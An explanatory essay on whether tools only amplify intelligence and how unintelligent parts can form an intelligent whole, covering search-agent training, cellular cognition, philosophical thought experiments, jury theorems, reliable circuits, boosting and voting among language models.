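The untrained model read fairly well for its size but could barely search. Reinforcement learning largely fixed this, and the model became slightly better at writing a first query than its 3-billion-parameter teacher. Reading improved much less and became the new bottleneck. After training, the model failed to find the answer 29% of the time but failed to read it from the right passage 45% of the time.

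The reading score also depended on how many steps the model had to follow. When Kotoge and colleagues let the untrained model write out its reasoning before answering, the share of answers it read correctly fell from 38.6% to 3.4%. It could evidently get many of the answers, but lost most of them when it took this extra step. This may be another reason Pandey's models seemed so poor at reading.

Reading search results well still matters in larger models. Zhao, Yu and Xu (2025), in *Beyond the limitation of a single query*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write several versions of each query and had a bigger model condense the results. The trained model answered 44.6% of questions correctly with this help and 36.4% without it. Better condensing models also raised the score, which ranged from 38.9% to 45.7% depending on the model used.

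In the same experiment, only the model trained with the better tools benefited from them overall. Zhao and colleagues took a model that had learned to search with one query at a time, told it to write several, and gave it the same help with reading. Its average score went from 33.2% to 33.0%. It did better on some sets of questions and worse on others, so the tools did have an effect.

### Why the first successes matter

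Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search only if some of its early attempts succeed. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used a method in which the model tries each question five times. The program then rates each attempt against the other four:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

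Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of five attempts is right and earns a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right attempt has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5. If all five are wrong, the model learns essentially nothing from the question because every attempt has the same reward.

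A model that is right 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The chance falls to 23% if the model is right 5% of the time, and to 3% at 0.6%, the average score of the untrained model in Kotoge and colleagues' experiment. They found this method too unstable for such a small model and used a different form of reinforcement learning. Adding a teacher helped further, because the model could imitate the teacher's successful searches before it had any of its own and learn from the teacher whenever it got an answer wrong.

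Another solution is to reward partly right answers. Unlike a reward only for exact answers, a reward for each correct word works like the clicks that let Ashby's thief find a combination one digit at a time. Jayadas and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using an 800-million-parameter model. After the same amount of training, models rewarded for partly right answers averaged about 31% on seven sets of questions, counting only exact answers, and those rewarded only for exact answers averaged 27%. The exact reward did worst in all three repetitions, but three are too few to be conclusive. The researchers also didn't record how often all five attempts at a question earned the same reward, so they couldn't confirm that such ties caused the difference.

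The best run raised the model's score from 9.2% to 35.2%. Six of the seven question sets contained no questions of the kind used in training, so the model had learned something fairly general about searching. It had no teacher model during this training, although larger models may have been used in its original development.

Much of what the model learned was how to finish with a valid answer. At the start of the best run, 72% of its attempts ended without one, often because it kept searching until it reached the length limit. By the end, only 1% did. The share of training questions it answered exactly right rose from about 5% to a peak of 22%. Among attempts that produced an answer, roughly 17% were right at the start and 22% at the peak. This comparison is crude, since the attempts it finished at the start were probably on easier questions, but it suggests that the untrained model could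 already do more than its score implied. That bears on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only strengthens existing ones.

### Is any of these models unintelligent?

All of these models are too capable to count as unintelligent in the sense the claim needs. Liu and colleagues list a score of 52.8% on MMLU for a model with 600 million parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and guessing would get 25%. The model also solves 59.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems, so it has some ability to solve many kinds of problems, though much less than a person. After the model learned to always search, its score on Bamboogle rose from 34.4 to 62.9, a larger improvement than the 1.7-billion-parameter model made.

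Pandey's smallest model is the closest to an unintelligent one. When given passages, it produced incoherent text and got no benefit from them. This fits the claim that tools only amplify intelligence, but the model was also compressed and hadn't been trained in the task, so a model of that size might still be able to learn to use a search engine.

An extreme test of the claim is a network whose parameters are still random, connected to a perfect search engine that returns the right answer to any query. The network writes by choosing almost at random from, say, 100,000 pieces of words. It would have to produce one marker to begin a query and another to end it, then copy an answer of perhaps two pieces between two more markers. The chance of getting these six choices right is about 1 in 100,000⁶, or 1 in 10³⁰. In practice it would never succeed, so reinforcement learning would have no success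 to reward.

The claim is right about this network. It has no tool-use skill, so *s* is zero and the quality of the search engine makes no difference. If an engineer changed the harness to send each question straight to the search engine and print the reply, the system would answer every question correctly, but the network would contribute nothing.

The network can, however, learn the missing skill. Training it to predict text gives it feedback on every word, even when its first guesses are random, and all the models in these experiments began this way. This training takes a lot of text and computing power. Teaching the resulting model to search takes far less. A full run of Jayadas and colleagues' training used about 20,000 questions and cost $120 to $140 in rented computing.

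## Can parts without intelligence make up an intelligent whole?

Human brains are intelligent, but they consist of nerve cells, and no single nerve cell can add up a bill or plan a journey. Unless a brain contains something besides its cells and the signals between them, unintelligent parts can make up an intelligent whole. Brains also evolved, and evolution has no foresight, so the whole doesn't need an intelligent builder either.

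People who believe in an immaterial soul would say that intelligence doesn't come from cells alone. The main evidence against them is that damage to particular areas of the brain takes away particular abilities, such as speaking or recognising faces. This is hard to explain if something other than the brain does the thinking. The premise about evolution is safer, since natural selection preserves whichever variants leave more descendants, and nothing has to know what a brain is for. But according to *Darwin's agential materials*, evolution worked with single cells that already had useful abilities, which many-celled bodies combined to solve larger problems. Perhaps, then, the cells have some intelligence themselves.

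### How intelligent is a cell?

The biologist Michael Levin thinks that cells and tissues solve problems of their own. If the organs of a tadpole's face start out in the wrong places, they move along unusual paths until the animal has a normal frog's face. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, count this as intelligence in the psychologist William James's sense of the ability to reach the same goal by different means. A magnet moving towards another magnet lacks this ability, because an obstacle stops it. McMillen and Levin don't claim that tissues have experiences or that their abilities come close to a person's. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) urged biologists to treat cells as "agents with agendas", though unthinking ones.

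In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that a single-celled amoeba, which has no nerve cells, adjusts its movement in anticipation of regularly recurring events.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, tried to put a number on such abilities by comparing an organism with a blind search:

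search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

An amoeba following a chemical trail covers ten times its own length in about 100 seconds. It would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds if it wandered at random, so the trail makes it 150 to 200 times faster. That is an efficiency of a little over 2, measured as the base-10 logarithm of the speedup.

Their other example is a flatworm whose head dissolves in a barium solution. Within 37 days it grows a new head that tolerates barium, a poison its ancestors presumably never encountered. About 2,700 genes change their activity in the new head. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that recovery depends on finding the right ten of them, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all. By this estimate, the worm is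 roughly 10²¹ times faster than blind search.

That figure is enormous mostly because it assumes all ten changes must be right at once, with no benefit from getting only some right. If each change helps a little by itself, the cells could test the 2,700 genes one at a time and finish in a single round. Beating a random walk is also a low bar, since a stone rolling downhill does it. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that organisms obviously outperform blind search, and say the measure is meant to allow comparisons. They also report objections from other researchers, including that real cognition requires internal representations that can be mistaken, and that experiments on learning in single cells have not always replicated.

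If Levin is right, nerve cells have some intelligence, though less than brains, and the brain alone would not prove that intelligence can come from parts that have none. But cells have parts too. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, a simple kind of learning in which a response fades as a stimulus repeats. Nobody thinks that one gene or protein in such a circuit can solve many kinds of problems. So the argument still holds on Levin's view, but it has to start from molecules instead of cells.

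A whole can do things that its parts cannot. For example, a rat can learn that pressing a lever brings food. McMillen and Levin point out that the cells that touch the lever are not the ones that receive the food, so no single cell has both experiences, and only the rat as a whole can connect them.

### Smaller and stupider homunculi

A traditional mistake in explaining the mind is to put another mind inside it. One example is the idea that people see because the eyes project a picture onto a screen in the brain, where a little man, or homunculus, looks at it. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* explains that this leaves sight unexplained, because the little man would need eyes and a brain of his own, with a smaller man inside, and so on forever.

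Dennett's answer was to keep the homunculi, or little men, but make them stupider. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes a 1978 passage in which a designer divides an ability among several homunculi, none of which has the whole ability. The designer then divides each of their jobs among homunculi that are even less clever. Eventually the jobs, such as picking the larger of two numbers, are so simple that the homunculi can "be replaced by a machine". The regress is finite because each level requires less intelligence than the one above. The philosopher Ned Block similarly describes the processes at the bottom as "so stupid" that they can explain intelligence without assuming it.

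Addition can be broken down completely in this way. Computers represent numbers using only the digits 0 and 1, so 6 is 110 (4 + 2 + 0) and 7 is 111 (4 + 2 + 1). To add them, we can imagine one clerk for each column. Each clerk receives the column's two digits and any carry from the clerk to the right, writes down one digit, and passes a carry to the left.

| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry received | Digit written | Carry passed on |
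|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leftmost digit, so the answer is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13. The clerks didn't need to know what the numbers were, but each had to count to three.

Switches can do the clerk's job. The clerk carries a 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming digits are 1. Each digit controls some switches, which close for a 1 and open for a 0. Two switches connected one after the other let current through only if both are closed. Each of the three possible pairs of digits controls one such pair of switches. The pairs of switches are connected side by side, so current gets through whenever at least two of the digits are 1. A few more switches produce the digit to write down.

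No single switch in an adding circuit can add. The ability comes from how the switches are connected, and the same switches in a different arrangement would give wrong answers or operate a lift. But addition is only one kind of problem, and other abilities may not divide into such simple parts. Language models are better evidence, because every step they take is simple arithmetic that switches can perform, yet even a fairly small model can answer about half the questions in an exam covering dozens of subjects. The arrangement that produces those answers came from training, not from a person's plan.

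Dennett later changed his mind about how the parts of a brain are arranged. In his 1978 version, they worked like a well-run office, in which every worker cooperates and reports to a superior. By 2008 he thought that nerve cells compete for energy and influence, and that he had stopped dividing "at least one step too early". He still held that a machine could replace an individual nerve cell, but he gave up the idea that an intelligent whole has to be orderly.

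### Minsky's society

Minsky, who had been sceptical of Ashby's searching machine, explained the mind without assuming a little man inside it in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. His example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End decides when it is high enough. Add relies on other agents to find a block, grasp it and move it. Builder alone is hardly more than a switch that turns on other agents, but the system made up of Builder and everything it controls knows how to build a tower.

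Agents can also conflict, as when a child wants both to keep building a block tower and to knock it down. Minsky suggested that a conflict among lower agents weakens the agent that controls them, so a rival can take over. This explains how a decision can be made without a central decision-maker.

The book is much less clear about which societies would be intelligent. Minsky proposed dozens of mechanisms for memory, learning and settling conflicts, including ways for new managing agents to form as a child grows. He gave no general rule for telling arrangements that could handle unfamiliar problems from those that would only produce a muddle, and he doubted that intelligence rests on any single principle. He may well have been right, but a theory of intelligence would still have to explain what makes an organisation the right one. Mathematicians have a precise answer for a much simpler kind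 of society, in which the parts only vote.

### Mistakes about parts and wholes

No single switch can add, but switches wired together can. To assume that whatever is true of the parts is true of the whole is the fallacy of composition. The fallacy of division is the reverse assumption, which would imply that every cell in an intelligent brain is intelligent.

A machine weighs nothing if none of its parts weighs anything, but not every property carries over from parts to whole in this way. A whole can even do the opposite of its parts. McMillen and Levin describe skin cells called keratocytes, which move towards one electrode in an electric field, while fragments of the same cells move towards the other. We therefore need to know which sort of property is involved before inferring anything about a whole from its parts. A machine can add even if none of its parts can, and if intelligence is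 an ability to solve problems, there is no obvious reason why it should be different.

Pointing out the fallacy doesn't prove that any particular whole is intelligent. *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995) gives the example of Bill, who has never sold uranium to North Korea. That doesn't settle whether his company has, so someone would have to look into what the company did. Similarly, one can find out whether a machine can add by giving it sums, and whether it is intelligent by giving it many kinds of problems, including some that its makers did not anticipate.

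### The mill and the Chinese room

Two famous arguments against thinking machines are mainly about experience and understanding, and neither shows that a machine can't solve problems.

The older argument comes from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagined a machine that could supposedly think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against one another but nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts.

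A visitor walking through an enlarged adding circuit would likewise see only switches and no numbers, yet the circuit would still add. So failing to find an ability in the parts is no evidence that the whole lacks it. Conscious experience is a harder case because nobody has broken it into parts and rebuilt it, as engineers have with addition.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recounts the philosopher William Lycan's good reply to a later argument of this kind. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a living person's brain, the molecules bouncing around would seem to have nothing to do with experience, yet the person would be having experiences. This should trouble anyone who thinks that brains produce experience, though not Leibniz, who thought that a brain, being made of parts, could not produce perception any more than a mill could.

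In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) offered a more modern argument, the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room while people push slips of Chinese writing under the door. The room contains a library of instructions in English, a scratch pad, and a blackboard with a number on it. If the number is 17, the person opens book 17, looks up the shapes on the slip, changes the notes on the pad as instructed, copies out other shapes as a reply, and writes a new number on the board. The instructions are so good that Chinese speakers outside find every reply sensible. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

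According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole. Searle answered that the person could memorise the library and do all the work mentally. Nothing outside the person would then be left to do the understanding, and the person would still not know what any of the Chinese meant.

Block replied that memorising the other parts doesn't get rid of them. Suppose the person does this as a job from nine to five. If someone asks a question in English during working hours, the person follows the memorised program and replies in Chinese, asking them to speak Chinese. After five, the same person can't follow a word of Chinese. Block concludes that one body contains two systems and that the English-speaking one is unaware of the other's thoughts. This shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the person's ignorance of Chinese. It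 doesn't settle whether the Chinese system really understands anything, and Block doubts that it is conscious.

By assumption, the room can answer whatever Chinese speakers ask, so it is intelligent in the sense that it can solve many kinds of problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, the broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes. Searle therefore agreed that mindless parts can make up a mind, since nerve cells that understand no Chinese can make up a brain that does. But he denied that carrying out the right program would be enough, regardless of what the parts were.

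Understanding may also depend on a system's past. Block imagines particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact copy of someone's brain. If connected to suitable inputs and outputs, the copy could solve an arithmetic problem, so Block considers it arguably intelligent. But nothing in Rome ever affected it, so it would not be thinking about the Pantheon even if it went through the same process as a person who was. On this view, intelligence depends on what a system can do, but having thoughts about the world depends partly on how the system came to be.

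### A machine with an answer for everything

Block's best-known machine, a thought experiment, challenges the idea that giving intelligent answers is enough for intelligence. Programmers write down every typed conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha for the whole hour, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

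Nobody could build it. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

Ashby puts the number of atoms in the visible universe at about 10⁷³. Storing the conversations as a branching tree would avoid much repetition but only delay the problem, because the tree also grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Block replies that the machine doesn't have to be possible in practice, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as just the ability to respond sensibly to anything, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition.

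Block calls the machine unintelligent because all it does is look things up in a table. He does say that every clever remark it makes was really its programmers', but he would still call it unintelligent if the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. He has no objection to intelligent machines in general. If people built one that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents.

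*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Dennett proposed changing the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the search for answers. Block saw this as a concession because it brings internal processes into the definition. He also thought it might exclude people, whose brains may only postpone such an explosion long enough to get by.

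Addition shows why Dennett's amendment is useful even if it fails as a definition. A table of every sum of two ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries. A clerk who adds one column at a time needs only 200 rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, because the same rules work in every column. They also work for eleven-digit numbers, which the table doesn't cover. A small set of parts can handle an enormous number of problems if it can reuse the same steps in new combinations.

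Block's table would be intelligent for an hour if judged only by its answers. In the 1995 chapter, Block describes intelligence as a capacity to solve problems, figure things out and make decisions, and looking up a stored reply is arguably none of these. The disagreement matters little for machines that can exist, because a real machine that deals sensibly with far more questions than it could store must be doing something besides looking up answers. It matters more for short or predictable tests, which a modest table can pass.

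### Programs that copy themselves

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer experiment that shows, on a small scale, how useful organisation gets started. Brains and computers don't show this because both already have a complicated history. The experiment began with 131,072 short programs, each a random string of 64 characters. The programming language had only ten instructions, which could move two pointers, change a character by one, copy a character from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a series of steps. Characters that weren't instructions did nothing.

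In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program, and then separated the halves. A program could overwrite itself and its partner, so both might change. The experiment had no target or reward.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. A typical self-copier was a short loop that copied one character into the neighbouring program, moved both pointers along, and started again. Lucky starting programs can't explain most cases, because only three takeovers occurred in another 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds each. Switching off the small random changes the computer made to the programs didn't prevent takeovers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

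Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a way to recognise a self-copier as soon as it appeared, without waiting for it to take over. They could then compare letting programs interact with generating new random ones.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before a self-copier appeared |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
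| Random programs, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, about half the characters being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a character that helps to line up the pointers also made common | 94,000 |

Interaction did better than purely random programs but much worse than random programs with a better mix of characters. Its essential contribution was to let self-copiers spread, which they can't do without it. The people who chose the better mixes knew that instructions matter and how the pointers work, so this is another case of knowledge shortening a search.

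The researchers also supplied the language and the interpreter that carries out its instructions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter stays fixed throughout. The choice of language strongly affects whether self-copiers appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried two versions of a language whose only instruction involves subtraction. The shortest self-copiers they could write by hand were 60 characters long in one version and 25 in the other, and none appeared by itself in billions of program runs.

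A self-copier is very far from intelligent. It does one thing in one way, whereas even a thermostat responds to the temperature. Copying matters because occasional errors produce variation that natural selection can act on. In runs that used the instructions of a real computer chip, early self-copiers often gave way to more robust ones that copied whole blocks of memory at once, but these were better only at copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems can develop and whether anyone could guide them towards more complex functions.

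### What the parts need

None of these arguments requires an intelligent part, and the objections from Searle and Block don't rule out building an intelligent machine from unintelligent parts. The parts must be arranged so that each can use the results of others, which lets a limited number of steps deal with problems that nobody listed in advance. The adding circuit has such an arrangement for one kind of problem, but an intelligent system needs one for many kinds, and neither Dennett nor Minsky explains how to build it.

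Such an arrangement could in principle have any history, including the accident in the swamp, but good arrangements are so rare that in practice something has to select them. Engineers can do this by working out a design, as they did for the adding circuit. Evolution and training do it by keeping changes that improve results, so they need partial successes to build on, like the clicks of Ashby's lock. This may be why self-copiers appeared in a language where a short loop was enough, but not in one where a self-copier would have needed 25 characters.

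Capable parts can't replace this selection, so a network with random parameters gains nothing from a perfect search engine until training has organised it.

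## When do many weak parts add up to a strong whole?

Many weak parts add up to a strong whole when each is right slightly more often than chance and they don't all make the same mistakes. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for voters, electronic gates and simple rules learned from examples. Each part's advantage over chance can be tiny, but voting can't help without it.

### Juries

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right decision. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and that voters are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

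A majority of three is right if all three voters are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the voter who is wrong, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). So

chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each of three voters is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57.5% of the time. If we write *p*, each voter's chance of being right, as ½ + *e*, where *e* is the edge over chance, then the majority is right with probability ½ + 1.5*e* − 2*e*³. When *e* is small, the last term hardly matters, and the majority has about one and a half times the edge of a single voter. When *e* is zero, the majority does no better than chance.

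For 101 voters, the same method adds up the probabilities of getting 51 right votes, 52, and so on up to 101.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 16% | 0.1% |

Large groups do well because the expected lead of the right answer grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root. If each voter's edge over 50% is halved, the group needs four times as many voters to be equally accurate. A majority of 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time will be right about 84% of the time, but voters who are each right 51% of the time need a group of about 2,500 to match that.

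With more than two possible answers, a group can vote for the right one even if each voter is wrong most of the time, because the right answer only has to be more popular than any single wrong one. If people answering the question about the mineral chose luster 31% of the time and each of the other three options 23% of the time, a large enough group would almost always choose luster.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

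The mathematician John von Neumann noticed that animal brains carry out long chains of computation reliably even though their components are noisy. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), this led him to guess that engineers could build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. In 1956 he described how to do it with majority gates, which take three inputs and output the value that at least two of them share. The carry in the adding circuit is such a majority. Majority gates can also do any other computation when combined with gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

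Condorcet assumed that someone counts the votes correctly, but a gate can fail while it is counting. Suppose it gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. If each incoming signal has an edge *e* over chance, the outgoing signal has

new edge = (1 − 2ε)(1.5*e* − 2*e*³)

The vote multiplies a small edge by 1.5, and the gate's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The edge grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, so ε must be below 1/6.

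If gates fail 1% of the time and signals start out wrong 10% of the time, one layer of gates cuts the error to 3.7%, two layers to 1.4%, and three to 1.1%. More layers can't push the error below 1%, because the last gate can always fail. Three layers also use 27 copies of the original signal. If the gates fail 20% of the time, the error instead rises from 10% to 22% after one layer, 27% after two and 31% after three, and it approaches 50% as more layers are added.

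Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, give a more general expression for the noise limit of three-input gates, which equals 1/6 for two-valued signals. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the limit for two-input gates at (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. That result holds for formulas, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Mathematicians conjecture that the limit is the same for circuits in which a gate can send its output to several others, but the problem is harder there because one failure can cause errors in several places.

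### Boosting

These results hold only if the voters and gates are independent. Boosting, a machine learning method, makes weak parts complement one another by training each new part on the earlier ones' mistakes.

A weak learner is a program that takes labelled examples, such as mushrooms marked edible or poisonous, and produces a rule that is right slightly more often than chance. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a program that can learn it to any desired accuracy. Kearns argued convincingly against the obvious approach of running the weak learner many times and combining its rules by vote. This could fail, for example, if the program produced the same rule every time.

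Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that a weak learner, one that does only slightly better than chance, can be turned into a strong one. His method uses the weak learner to train three rules, each on a different selection of examples. The first rule is trained on ordinary examples. For the second, Schapire filters the examples so that the first rule is right on only half of them, which forces the weak learner to find something new to beat chance. For the third, he keeps only the examples on which the first two rules disagree. The final prediction is the majority vote of the three rules.

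If each rule is wrong with probability *a* on the examples selected for it, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³, the same expression as for three jurors. This reduces an error of 45% only to 42.5%, but Schapire then repeats the procedure, combining three groups of three rules, then three of those larger groups, and so on. Eight levels, using up to 3⁸ = 6,561 rules, bring the error below 0.1%.

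The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the weak learner can beat chance on any selection of examples, however awkward. Kearns and Valiant found a family of problems that a program can learn weakly but not strongly when all possible examples are equally likely. Boosting also needs someone to supply the right answers for the training examples.

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Schapire developed a few years later, is simpler to use. It gives every training example a weight. After each round it raises the weights of the examples that the newest rule got wrong and lowers the others, until that rule is right on exactly half of them by weight. In the final vote, more accurate rules count for more. If every rule beats chance by at least γ on the weighted examples it was trained on, then after *T* rounds

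share of training examples wrong ≤ exp(−2γ²*T*)

With γ = 0.1, each rule is right at least 60% of the time. After 500 rounds, the bound on training error is exp(−10), or about 0.0045%. With fewer than 22,000 training examples, a single mistake would exceed the bound, so the final vote must be right on all of them. The bound doesn't cover new examples, on which the vote may do worse.

The same expression also limits how often a majority of *T* independent voters can be wrong if each has an edge of γ. For a jury, this limit depends on the assumption that members' errors are unrelated. AdaBoost doesn't need that assumption because it reweights the training examples after each round, giving more weight to those the latest classifier got wrong.

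### How small an edge is enough

These theorems support part of the claim that tools only amplify intelligence. Combining parts amplifies an advantage over chance that they already have, so a thousand people guessing by coin toss are no more accurate together than one.

But a part needs much less than intelligence to do better than chance. Schapire points out that a program that is right on 51% of cases is enough, provided it can manage this for every selection of examples. A rule such as "mushrooms with red caps are poisonous" might be right that often, though it only checks the colour of the cap. Even a part that is right only 45% of the time is useful if we know this, because we can do the opposite of what it recommends.

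So the theorems allow unintelligent parts, as long as the parts' answers have some connection to the truth. In boosting, that connection comes from the labelled examples.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

Language models often learn from similar text, so they may make the same errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compares stock predictions by three models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The majority prediction was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a typical model alone. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

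A common way to measure the loss is to estimate how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical errors. For the three models ρ was 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models acting as judges was worth about two independent ones and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. By the formula above, nine judges are worth two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the method had access to the right answers.

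*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that accuracy stops improving in this way. In its mathematical model, a shared influence and private luck together determine whether each voter is right. Adding voters cancels out the luck but not the shared influence, so accuracy approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below *x*, Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation, and ρ is now the share of the variation that comes from the shared influence. If voters are right 55% of the time and ρ is only 0.1, the limit is about 65%. Without the shared influence, a thousand of these voters would almost never be wrong.

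On multiple-choice questions, a majority vote can fail when many models choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

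Researchers can measure these patterns and allow for them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose how many votes a proposal should need. A simple majority isn't always best, since accepting faulty code may do far more harm than rejecting good code.

### Voting and dividing the work

Voting makes a group more reliable at something its members can already do some of the time, but it can't produce an answer that none of them proposed. Dividing a task doesn't have this limit, because each part can do a step that is useless alone. The adding circuit and Dennett's ever stupider homunculi both rely on such division.

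Mistakes accumulate over many steps, as they do in a language model's search loop. If each of a task's 100 steps goes right 99% of the time, the whole task goes right only 37% of the time. Voting on each step can correct these mistakes, so it works well with splitting a task into steps.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is an early example. Some of its programs analysed the clue, others searched a large store of text, and others turned the results into candidate answers, often hundreds of them. Dozens of programs then scored each candidate. One might check whether the dates fitted, another whether the answer was the right type of thing, and another how closely a passage's wording matched the clue. Each score was a weak guide by itself, but Watson combined them using weights it had learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions with known answers.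 It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough. People designed the stages and wrote the scoring programs, but none of those programs could have played the game alone.

### A million steps without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked language models to write out the whole list of moves, the models nearly always failed with more than five or six disks.

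In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model. They used a fresh copy of the model for each move. Each copy received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. A harness requested each move repeatedly until one reply was three votes ahead of every other.

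If the right move has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

Suppose the model gets one in every thousand moves wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is then as follows.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision at each step | Chance of finishing without an error |
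|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger voting lead, because each extra vote in the lead makes a mistake about a thousand times rarer. The method works only if the steps are small. If each copy had to write 1,000 moves at once, it would get them all right only about a third of the time, and with a million moves it would almost never do so.

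The calculation assumes that errors are independent. When the researchers tried 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times. This supports the assumption only weakly, because errors were so rare that a repeat would have been unlikely anyway. In the full puzzle, some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Another warning sign was that replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw out overlong or wrongly formatted replies instead of repairing them, which made it much rarer for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong.

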